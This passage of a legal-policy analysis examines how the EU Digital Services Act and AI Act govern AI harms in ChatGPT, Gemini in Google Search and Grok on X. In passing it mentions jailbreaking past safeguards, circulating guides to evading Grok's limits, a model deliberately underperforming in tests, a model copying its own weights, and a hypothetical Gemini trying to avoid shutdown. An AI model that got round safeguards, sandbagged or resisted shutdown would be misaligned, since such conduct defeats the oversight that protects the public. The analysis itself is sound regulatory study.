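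Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that illegal material from ChatGPT can reach many people without any one text spreading. ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to amplify such material, but it is always available to produce it on demand and fit it to the user's level of understanding. A million users could each receive the same forbidden content in different words.

The comparison with search engines is only partly convincing. A search engine leads readers to a page that is already public, while ChatGPT may write something new that only one user will ever see. "Dissemination" is still a fair description if many users can easily obtain the same illegal instructions. It is a strained one if a single novice finds a clever way past the safeguards, and that case is the main worry in biology.

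### Public security

The third category in Article 34 avoids both problems because it covers actual or foreseeable negative effects on public security, whether or not any content is illegal or disseminated. Both attacks in the hypothetical would clearly have such effects, and Lorente and Gardhouse also place help with phishing and biological threats under public security.

OpenAI could hardly call the harm unforeseeable if its own system cards describe tests for it. Article 34 also covers risks from the use of a service and requires providers to consider intentional manipulation of the service, which weakens any objection that the risk comes from the criminal. "Jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards, is an example of such manipulation.

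If the novice never triggers a web search, it is unclear whether the designation covers the conversation. Less of the risk also stems from ChatGPT if three other chatbots give the same answer.

### What Article 35 could demand

Many measures could qualify as "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective. The list also included identity checks for users and "unlearning", which removes a specific ability such as pathogen design. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure technically feasible. However, the survey is two years old, and the experts were asked to assume that companies would carry out the measures well and that competent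 regulators would supervise them.

**Filters** are the easiest measure for OpenAI to add, because they don't change the model. A second program reads the conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so a filter needs regular testing and repair. OpenAI may choose to scan every prompt, but it could object if the Commission ordered it to, because Article 8 of the DSA prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store.

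**Account checks** would limit the most sensitive help to people with a legitimate need. A virologist could prove where they work and get detailed answers, while other users would get more cautious ones. This could be effective against novices, who couldn't show that they work in a laboratory. It would also burden students and independent security researchers, and require OpenAI to hold more personal data, so it would be easier to justify for a few topics than for the whole service.

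OpenAI could also **change the model itself**, by training it to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI tested leaving material out on protein models that anyone can download, and reported in October 2026 that the method was effective and selective but that further training might undo it. That weakness matters less for ChatGPT, because its users cannot retrain the model.

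Article 35 gives providers considerable choice, so the Commission would probably have to show that filters and account checks were not enough before it could insist on retraining. Repeated jailbreaks would be good evidence. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards only have to be reasonable and effective, not perfect. The DSA leaves open how much risk may remain, which is the most important question for a weapon that could kill thousands.

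### The Code of Practice, step by step

The AI Act's Code of Practice gives a more detailed answer. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers models with systemic risk. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has signed it.

Before release, the developer must have a safety framework that sets out how it will assess its models and respond to the results. The framework must include an estimate of when the developer will build a model that reaches the next level of danger. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

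**Identifying the risks.** The developer looks for any systemic risk that its model may pose, but it must always include four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to carry out such attacks, or makes the attacks much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
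- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The virus falls under the first risk, and the hospital network usually falls under the third. A signatory cannot simply leave weapons out, as a provider under the DSA might try to do.

To analyse the risks, the developer works out how an attack might happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests can include uplift studies like those described above. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to get dangerous help from the model, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The developer must normally bring in independent evaluators. Under the Code, 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations.

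**Deciding what is acceptable.** The developer defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on capability. At one level, a model might give novices substantial help with a known pathogen, and at a higher level it might help experts create a new one. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced it, and may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market.

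The main weakness of the procedure is that the developer sets these levels itself. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the result depends on companies' decisions about what "safe" means or when to stop testing, and that nobody makes companies disclose them as decisions. This is somewhat too strong, since the Code requires developers to justify their criteria. But two companies can justify very different limits, and the AI Office has no fixed limit of its own to compare them with. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter which similarly argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check them.

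The Code's examples of safeguards, such as filters, training the model to refuse and giving vetted users access first, overlap with what Article 35 could require. But the Code's safeguards must work wherever the developer offers the model, including through its programming interface, and must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

**Protecting the weights.** A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without any filter. At a minimum, the developer must protect the weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider, because it might copy its own weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

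By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must have given the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include the relevant test results and at least five random examples from each test. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office does not have to approve anything before the launch, so a developer's mistaken judgement about the risks may be discovered only after the public has access to the model.

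**Reporting incidents.** Once the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it normally has a fixed time to send a first report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights.

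These deadlines do not apply if the developer catches the novice before anyone is hurt. The Code treats this as a "near miss", which can require the developer to redo its assessment and update the model report. This is a gap in the early warning system, because a near miss with a pathogen would be worth knowing about within days.

The Code also requires each company to make specific people responsible for these tasks. The person who monitors risk, for example, should not also run product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers companies a checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

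### Who has signed

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice*, 2025), which is the one relevant to biological and cyber attacks.

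Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Meta απορρίπτει τις πιέσεις των Βρυξελλών για τους κανόνες Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Meta has since joined a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which does not address weapons. No Chinese developer had signed in 2025, as TechInformed noted, and none of the large ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, had done so by September 2026.

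Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must show compliance by other means, and a Commission spokesman warned in 2025 that they might face closer scrutiny. But they are not bound by the Code's details, such as its deadlines of two or five days for reporting serious incidents. The Act itself requires them to report such incidents "without undue delay". Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, but the Code's own objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

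The Commission has begun to check both groups. In late August 2026 it asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request does not imply a violation. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can test a model itself and require changes.

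### When a dangerous model is no longer among the most advanced

The AI Act is also limited, because it defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models. A dangerous model can therefore stop counting as a systemic risk just because other models have improved.

How easily this happens depends on which of Hacker and colleagues' three readings of the word "specific" applies. As an invented example, suppose that in 100,000 attempts at a biological attack, a novice succeeds once with the internet alone, twice with an ordinary model, and ten times with the newest model.

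The first reading would exclude biological attacks entirely, because the ordinary model also helps a little with them. Lawmakers cannot have intended this, since Recital 110 lists biological weapons as a concern.

Hacker and colleagues think the second reading prevails. The newest model poses a systemic risk under that reading because ten is far more than two. The reading fits the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

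On the third, it would not matter that the ordinary model shares the ability, so all models that give real help could count.

Suppose that a year later every major developer has a model that raises the number to ten. On the second reading, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, although the chance of an attack with the original model has not fallen. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem", which the third reading would avoid.

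The second reading has some merit even here, because stricter safeguards on one model may achieve little if ten others offer the same help. The Code's exemption from weight security follows the same logic. But this logic assumes that an attacker can switch models easily, and a novice may well use whichever chatbot is already on their phone. It also means that one careless release can lower the standard for everyone.

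An old model above the computation threshold does not leave the strict regime automatically, because its developer would first have to contest the presumption. The threshold itself may change. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. This would save the AI Office work but worsen the moving target problem. Separately, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

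Smaller models can fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk rules from the start. The Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model slightly behind them may still be dangerous. In 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. A specialised model that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not cover it.

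The DSA has an advantage here because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, its duties do not depend on whether a service is among the most advanced. If OpenAI keeps an old model in ChatGPT because it is cheap to run, the DSA still requires it to assess that model's effects on public security, as far as the designation extends. The AI Act covers more products, but the DSA may be more reliable for an ageing model in a very popular product.

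### The four questions for biological and cyber help

1. **Is there a designated service?** Yes, if the novice uses ChatGPT. If they use the same model through its programming interface or in a small company's app, there is none, and only the AI Act's duties on the model's developer apply.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Yes. Public security covers both kinds of attack, and public health also covers the biological one. Illegal content is a much weaker basis, because many useful answers are legal and a private answer may not count as dissemination.

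3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Probably, since deliberate misuse is a form of use. OpenAI can still argue that a conversation without a web search is not part of the designated service, or that the novice could have got the same help elsewhere.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** It can do both, but OpenAI may start with filters and account checks. The Commission would have a good case for retraining if users kept getting past them. The AI Act reaches further, because OpenAI must also keep the risk from the versions it sells to other companies acceptable.

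## Gemini in Google Search: when one risk assessment stands in for another

In ChatGPT's case, the AI Act filled several gaps in the DSA because the AI Act's duties apply to a model in every product that uses it. Recital 118 of the AI Act may weaken that protection. It suggests that when a model is part of a designated service, the service's DSA risk assessment can also count as compliance with the AI Act. This could matter for ChatGPT, now that it is a designated search engine, but Google Search is larger, and Google has assessed its risks under the DSA every year since 2023.

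Google Search uses Gemini models in two features. AI Overviews are short summaries that appear with the links. AI Mode is a chat where people can ask follow-up questions and attach photos or files. Users have to click to enter AI Mode, but they cannot switch off either feature, according to *Google Search*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children. AI Overviews reached a few EU countries in early 2025 and all except France by October (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The Gemini app is separate from Search.

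### Recital 118, sentence by sentence

The European Union's *Recital 118* has five sentences:

1. The AI Act's duties on AI models and systems complement the DSA's duties on the services that embed them. Both laws therefore apply to Gemini in Search.
2. To the extent that a designated service embeds a model or system, that model or system comes under the DSA's rules on systemic risk. This is the clearest sign in either law that Google must assess Gemini as part of Search.
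3. "Consequently", the law should presume compliance with the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act, unless "significant systemic risks not covered" by the DSA emerge and someone identifies them in the model.
4. Providers of designated services must assess their services' systemic risks, including those from algorithmic systems and misuse.
5. Providers must also take appropriate measures against the risks, while respecting fundamental rights.

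The end of the recital only summarises Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, whereas the presumption could change a company's duties. How far it does so depends on which duties "correspond". The closest match is between Articles 34 and 35 and the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks. The DSA has no real counterpart to the AI Act's duties to protect a model's weights from theft or to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so Google would have to comply with those even if the presumption applied.

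### How much weight the presumption has

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, makes no exception for models in designated services. It does contain a presumption of conformity for developers who follow European harmonised standards, so the lawmakers knew how to make such a presumption binding by writing it into an article.

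If Google had never assessed Gemini under the AI Act, it could therefore hardly defend itself by citing Recital 118 alone. The recital might still influence enforcement. The Commission could accept a DSA assessment as evidence and spend its time on other companies, or Google could argue against a fine by saying it had relied on the recital in good faith.

The recital does not specify who has to identify an uncovered risk. The provider of Search has little reason to look for one, since finding it would add to the group's duties. Gemini's developers would probably find it by testing the model, but the presumption could relieve them of the duty to run those tests. That would be circular, because the risk that made the tests necessary would go unnoticed without them. The AI Office is better placed to identify such a risk, because it can evaluate models itself and a scientific panel of independent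 experts can alert it to a dangerous one.

For Google, the Code of Practice largely avoids this problem. As a signatory, Google has committed to assessing Gemini for the Code's four compulsory risks, whatever its DSA assessment contains. A company that has not signed the Code would have more to gain from the presumption.

### Whether the presumption protects the developer

Google Ireland Limited files the DSA assessments for Search, while Google DeepMind, another part of the group, develops Gemini. The recital does not make clear whose AI Act duties it refers to.

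There is a case for including the developer in the presumption. The recital refers to risks in "such models", and the AI Act makes developers responsible for the duties concerning models' systemic risks. A company that only embeds someone else's model in a search engine has few comparable duties, so a presumption for that company alone would achieve little.

Bing's image generator, for example, runs on OpenAI's DALL·E models, according to Microsoft. If Microsoft's assessment of Bing also fulfilled OpenAI's duties, OpenAI would be relying on the work of a company that did not train the models, does not control their other uses, and may not know how OpenAI tested them.

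The words "to the extent that" suggest a narrower reading, in which the presumption covers a model only as part of the designated service. Google's DSA assessment could then count for the risks of Gemini in Search, but not for its risks in the separate app or in products that other companies build on it, or for risks that arise during training. Google has to assess all of these risks anyway, so the presumption would save it little work.

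The presumption would matter more for a model that exists only inside a designated service. Suppose a social network trained a very capable model for its own assistant and never sold it. The network's DSA assessment might then be the only one, and the people writing it might be content moderation specialists who had never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

### What Google and Microsoft have reported

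The Commission treated an embedded model's errors as a matter for the DSA even before the AI Act became law. On 14 March 2024 it asked Microsoft about Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer, and it also sent Google Search questions about generative AI. In May it made a binding demand for internal documents that Microsoft had not supplied. According to EUbusiness, the Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the DSA over "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Table.Media's *DSA* (2024) gives the deadline as 27 May, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament elections.

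Google sent the Commission a separate risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in Europe. MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025) reported that the Commission was still reviewing it in August 2025. By then, people in several countries had been using the feature for months.

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers the year to June 2025. Google describes possible harms in 42 "risk statements" and applies 39 of them to Search. For each, it estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be without safeguards, then how much risk remains with them. The statements fall under nine headings, from illegal content to public health. Public security, which Article 34 names, has no heading, though Google may deal with it under civic discourse.

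Google's risk assessment covers AI Overviews in about a page. Google says each summary must be based on high-quality web pages and stay close to their content, and that this makes hallucinations "very rare". Before a summary appears, classifiers (programs that sort text into types) check whether the user seems to be looking for hate speech, sexual or violent material, or information about private individuals. Google also had testers try to make the feature produce unwanted output before launch, and it uses reports from users to train the underlying model.

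Google gives no error rate to support "very rare". It is much more precise about other parts of Search, reporting for instance that it removed over 1.7 billion web addresses for infringing intellectual property.

The report's general discussion of AI is mostly about how "bad actors" could use generative AI for influence campaigns, scams, phishing, cyber attacks and spam. This is a reasonable concern for a search engine that indexes the whole web, but it is separate from what Gemini itself can do or tends to do. Google says in the same chapter that it tests its own models, including with AI agents trained to find weaknesses, but gives no results. It expects to assess the effects of large models "across all relevant risks" in future years.

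Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists the auditor's recommendations for improving how Google assesses risk under Article 34(1) and under Article 34(2), which sets out the factors that providers must consider. The auditor could object that an assessment ignored the model, but does not have to test the model's abilities.

Microsoft also focuses on what users do. Bing's transparency report describes classifiers that check users' prompts. Microsoft's report on disinformation refers readers to Bing's second and third annual DSA assessments for the remaining risks to civic discourse.

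### False answers in search summaries

Google argues in its report that a search engine cannot remove anything from the web, because only website owners and hosts can. This is a good defence for a list of links, but it does not work for a false sentence written by Gemini, which Google can prevent or delete. Google already applies stricter content rules to features such as AI Overviews than to ordinary links, partly because users may find these features more credible.

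There is little direct evidence of how often the summaries are wrong. According to figures cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service, the likelihood that chatbots repeat false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Those figures cover chatbots in general and are over a year old. A search summary that stays close to good sources should do better, but it can still misstate what a page says or rely on a bad one.

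More recent tests cast doubt on the safeguards, at least for children. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds, with Google's SafeSearch filter configured. AI Overviews and AI Mode failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm and received its lowest rating. The results suggest that Google's classifiers miss more than the company's report implies, though they don't show how often summaries are false. Protecting minors is also a priority for European regulators. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national authorities under the DSA, presents the law's risk rules as a key safeguard for minors.

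Even correct summaries can cause harm if people stop visiting the sites behind them. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, joined media organisations in a complaint to Germany's DSA regulator that called AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer". In April 2026 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, took up a complaint from newspaper publishers about AI Overviews and AI Mode. It acted under Article 65(2) of the DSA, which lets a national authority ask the Commission to examine a designated service (AGCOM, 2026). The DSA clearly covers this risk to media pluralism, which comes less from Gemini's abilities than from the summary's position in the world's most popular search engine.

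### What counts as "covered"

The extent to which the presumption displaces the AI Act depends on what "covered" means. A risk could be covered if it falls into one of Article 34's categories, or only if the provider's assessment has dealt with it. The first reading fits the wording better, because the recital refers to risks not covered by the DSA and does not mention the assessment.

That reading has a bad result for weapons. Help with a biological attack threatens public security, so the DSA covers it on paper, and Google could claim the presumption even if nobody had examined Gemini's knowledge of biology for the DSA assessment. It would make more sense to apply the presumption only as far as the provider has actually assessed a risk, since the recital bases the presumption on the provider's duty to assess and reduce risks under the DSA. But this argument relies on the presumption's purpose,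 and Google could respond by citing the literal wording.

Either reading covers false answers about elections, for example if an AI Overview told voters that they could register on polling day when the deadline had passed a week earlier. Hacker and colleagues place such errors under Article 34's protection of democratic processes, and false statements about individuals under fundamental rights. Google already uses classifiers to recognise searches about elections, so it could stop showing summaries for them and display official sources instead.

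The presumption does almost no harm here, because the AI Act deals poorly with false answers. Its Code of Practice lists a model's tendency to hallucinate as something developers should consider, but not as one of the four risks they must always assess. The AI Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, but Hacker and colleagues point out that these rules do not apply to many ordinary chatbots. They do not apply to most search summaries either.

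It is doubtful that a DSA risk assessment would fully cover manipulation. If AI Mode gradually steered many people towards one party, the effect on elections would fall under Article 34, and Hacker and colleagues see some overlap here between the Code and the DSA. But the Code also covers manipulation of a few important decision-makers. A model that persuaded a company's directors to agree to a disastrous merger would not obviously harm elections, public health or fundamental rights. Manipulation is also hard to detect. Each answer in a long conversation might be accurate even if the overall selection of facts was unbalanced, and a classifier that checks single queries would miss that.

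Article 34 has no category for loss of control, so the risk is mostly not covered. A provider could assess its effects on public security, but would also have to show that the risk stems from Search. A model has few chances to escape control while writing summaries. It has more during training, or as an agent with access to computers, but both are outside the designated service.

If the AI Office found that Gemini tried to avoid being shut down, the exception in Recital 118 would apply. The recital leaves open whether Google would then lose the presumption for that risk alone or for the whole model. The narrower reading fits the wording about "corresponding" duties better.

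### What the 2026 regulation changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the AI Act's new Article 75(1)(b), the AI Office alone, instead of national authorities, supervises and enforces the Act for AI systems that are a designated service or part of one. This applies to the system's provider. It also applies to a company that uses the system, but only if that company belongs to the same group as the provider.

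Gemini in Search would come under the AI Office even without Article 75(1)(b), because Article 75(1)(a) covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the model. Article 75(1)(b) matters more when the model comes from outside the group, as OpenAI's models do in Bing. Article 75(1)(b) also has no exceptions, whereas Article 75(1)(a) leaves some systems to national authorities, including some in banking and critical infrastructure.

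The AI Office can now inspect premises, order access to these systems, appoint outside experts and impose fines. But this changes who enforces the AI Act's duties without adding any, and the Act places few duties on a search summary as a system. The Commission already had sole power to enforce the duties on the model. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time posts, of which the Commission could fill 15 by moving existing employees. Under the adopted law, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure.

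Hacker and colleagues read Recital 15 of that proposal, on the relationship between the two laws, as "DSA primacy". On their reading, the Commission's DSA team alone would be responsible for investigating embedded AI in advance, and the AI Office would act afterwards.

The adopted regulation keeps the passage almost unchanged as Recital 32. The DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are still the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system in a designated service. The AI Office keeps its powers to investigate and punish violations of the AI Act after the event. Lawmakers added that central supervision is appropriate because these services can cause "complex and large societal harms".

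So the DSA does come first, but "exclusive" is too strong, since a first point of entry need not be the only one. The recital also concerns the assessment of AI systems and does not mention suspending Article 55 for models. Most importantly, it lets the DSA team ask the AI Office about an "earlier or parallel risk assessment" under the AI Act, which would make little sense if the DSA assessment had replaced that one. This is good evidence against a broad reading of Recital 118, though it too comes only from a recital.

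The two teams cannot freely use each other's information. Under Recital 32, the Commission may use information it obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) likewise limits the use of information the AI Office collects about AI systems to the purposes of the AI Act. If the AI Office's tests showed that Gemini often misstated voting rules, the DSA team could ask for an opinion, but it would need Google's consent to use the test results in a case about Search.

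### Less duplication or a missing assessment

There are good reasons to avoid assessing the same risk twice. If Google has already examined how AI Overviews might mislead voters, a second report in a different format would cost money without adding protection. Two regulators might also demand incompatible measures. The 2026 regulation lists overlaps and inconsistent interpretations among the problems authorities should avoid, and some of the scholars whom Hacker and colleagues survey fear that conflicting or duplicate assessments could hold back innovation.

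This argument works only if the assessments examine the same thing, which Hacker and colleagues doubt. A developer typically tests a model for a narrow set of dangers, while a platform looks at content moderation and fundamental rights. Both may miss what happens when a search engine shows a model's error to millions of people. They think the premise of Recital 118 can hold only if Google examines the model and the service together and treats AI as changing every existing risk.

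The DSA starts with the finished product and may never reach the model, which is the opposite of the weakness that Bassini and Palumbo found in the AI Act. If regulators let the DSA assessment stand in for the AI Act's, they may lose the only assessment that starts with the model. Palumbo has also questioned how much political discretion such vague rules on systemic risk give, and to whom. The word "covered" is a good example, since whoever interprets it decides which law applies.

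Google's published report gives this concern some support. It covers harmful content in detail and Gemini only briefly. That would be acceptable if a separate assessment under the AI Act dealt with the model, but the report would not be an adequate replacement for that assessment. Regulators could avoid most of the duplication by letting Google reuse its test results in both assessments, without presuming that either assessment is complete.

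### The four questions for Gemini in Google Search

1. **Is there a designated service?** Yes, Google Search, which includes AI Overviews and AI Mode. The separate Gemini app and the products that other companies build on Gemini are not part of it.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Yes for false answers about elections, health or individuals, and for help with weapons. Manipulation is covered only if it leads to a listed harm, such as distorting an election. Loss of control has no category of its own.

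3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Yes, if a summary or an answer in AI Mode causes the harm, because writing it is part of how Search functions. Risks from Gemini's training or from its use elsewhere do not stem from Search.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** It can do both, since Google develops Gemini and already uses reports from Search users to train it. Switching off summaries for sensitive searches would be quicker and probably enough for false election answers. It would leave Gemini's abilities as they are, so the AI Act's duties on the developer remain necessary, whatever Recital 118 presumes.

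## Grok on X: sexualised images, a platform investigation and a new ban

The Commission suspects that X, Elon Musk's social network, did not send it an advance risk assessment for Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. Google had sent one for AI Overviews. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to edit real photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed, and millions of sexualised images appeared on X. If the DSA can ever reach a model's behaviour, it should be able to here, because a designated service published the images and the model's developer belongs to the same corporate group.

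### From the first images to the restrictions

X has offered Grok since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can ask it to write text, make images or add context to a post. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of sexualised images to 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users needed only a photo of a real person and a short prompt. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) describes images in which Grok had undressed children, put them in sexualised poses or shown them being physically hurt.

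The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated about three million images of women and children, according to The News' *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders’ systems under DSA* (2026). Vergnolle cites CCDH's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "Sexualised" covers more than nudity, so some of the images of adults may have been legal. The child sexual abuse images make up less than 1% of CCDH's total but are the most clearly illegal.

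X restricted the feature on 8 January and also reserved some of Grok's functions for paying subscribers. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said this changed nothing because child abuse material was not a premium privilege.

xAI announced technical limits on image generation in January, but in June the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, the chatbot's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users told it the people shown had not consented. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that by October xAI, now renamed SpaceXAI,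 had restricted the standalone chatbot further. Users in Britain, for example, can no longer use it to view, make or share pornography.

### What the Commission alleges

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced formal proceedings on 26 January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) sets out two suspected failures, which would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA:

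- X may not have diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
- X may not have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before it deployed Grok functions with a critical impact on those risks.

The second allegation also matters for OpenAI and Google, because the Commission evidently counts AI features inside an existing service as new "functionalities". The allegation leaves open whether switching to a stronger model without changing the feature would also count.

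X had reason to expect the risk. The Commission had asked it about Grok in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts from the @grok account that summer. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The omission is a fault only in the later two, because X submitted the first in September 2023, before Grok came to the platform. In one of the reports, X calls child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its dissemination as a low risk. X also treats the protection of minors in the reports mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which does not protect a child whose photo someone else uploads.

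The Commission also extended an investigation from December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The DSA clearly covers this use of Grok, since the model ranks posts.

In December 2026 the Grok investigation was still open, and there was no public sign that the Commission had issued preliminary findings, which formally set out its objections. Once it issued them, X could inspect the file and reply before any final decision. Such cases are slow; the Commission opened one against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was still deciding in October whether X had broken British law over Grok.

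The Commission can act before a case ends. Евроком's *ЕК обяви ново разследване срещу чатбота Grok на Илон Мъск* (2026) notes that formal proceedings allow it to order temporary measures or accept commitments from the company. There is no public sign that it has done either over Grok.

### The model, the product and the platform

The harm on X had three sources. One was the model's ability to turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic image of the same person undressed. A shop's virtual fitting room uses a closely related but harmless ability to change the clothes in a customer's photo. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained the model on child abuse material. If they are true, part of the fault lies in the training data.

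The risk also came from the Grok product, which accepted photos of strangers together with requests to undress them. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A legal complaint alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails". If so, Grok differed from other chatbots mainly in its safeguards rather than in what its model could do.

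X itself was the third source. Grok has an account there, so it could publish an altered picture immediately, and other users could share it with the victim's colleagues or classmates. Someone could still use a picture made in a private app for blackmail, but it would not reach a large audience by itself.

A DSA order can most easily change how X spreads the images. X could stop Grok from posting pictures, remove the existing ones and block re-uploads. An order could also change the version of Grok inside X, because Article 35 covers a service's features. X could disable photo editing there or make Grok refuse any request to undress a person.

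Requiring X to change the model would be harder to justify, because X, like OpenAI, could argue that a good filter is enough. In the Meta case, the Commission suggested identity checks for advertisers, better reporting tools and warnings to banks, none of which involves changing a model. X's argument would be weaker, though, because Grok kept making such images after the January restrictions.

The deepfakes that Wired found in June were on Grok.com, which is not a designated service. An order to remove photo editing from X would leave it available there. The Commission would have to designate Grok.com separately. The estimate of 83.5 million users does not show that the site qualifies, because the estimate is not for the EU.

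### Whether X's duties reach xAI

X's European subsidiary can switch Grok off on the platform but cannot retrain the model. Whether the Commission can order the developer to retrain it depends on who counts as the "provider" of X, a term the DSA does not define.

The European Commission interprets "provider" broadly in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A provider is any economic unit that offers the service, even if the unit consists of several companies and the shareholder who controls them. The Commission reasoned that a subsidiary might do no more than carry out its parent's instructions, in which case the parent has to take the decisions needed to comply. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that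 this idea comes from EU competition law and extends liability up the chain of ownership.

The Commission addressed the decision to X's European company, two holding companies and Musk personally. One of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, owned both X and X.AI Corp., the company behind Grok. X.AI Corp. itself was not an addressee. On this reading, the Commission could order X.AI Holdings to change how Grok works on X without first proving that X.AI Corp. provides a social network.

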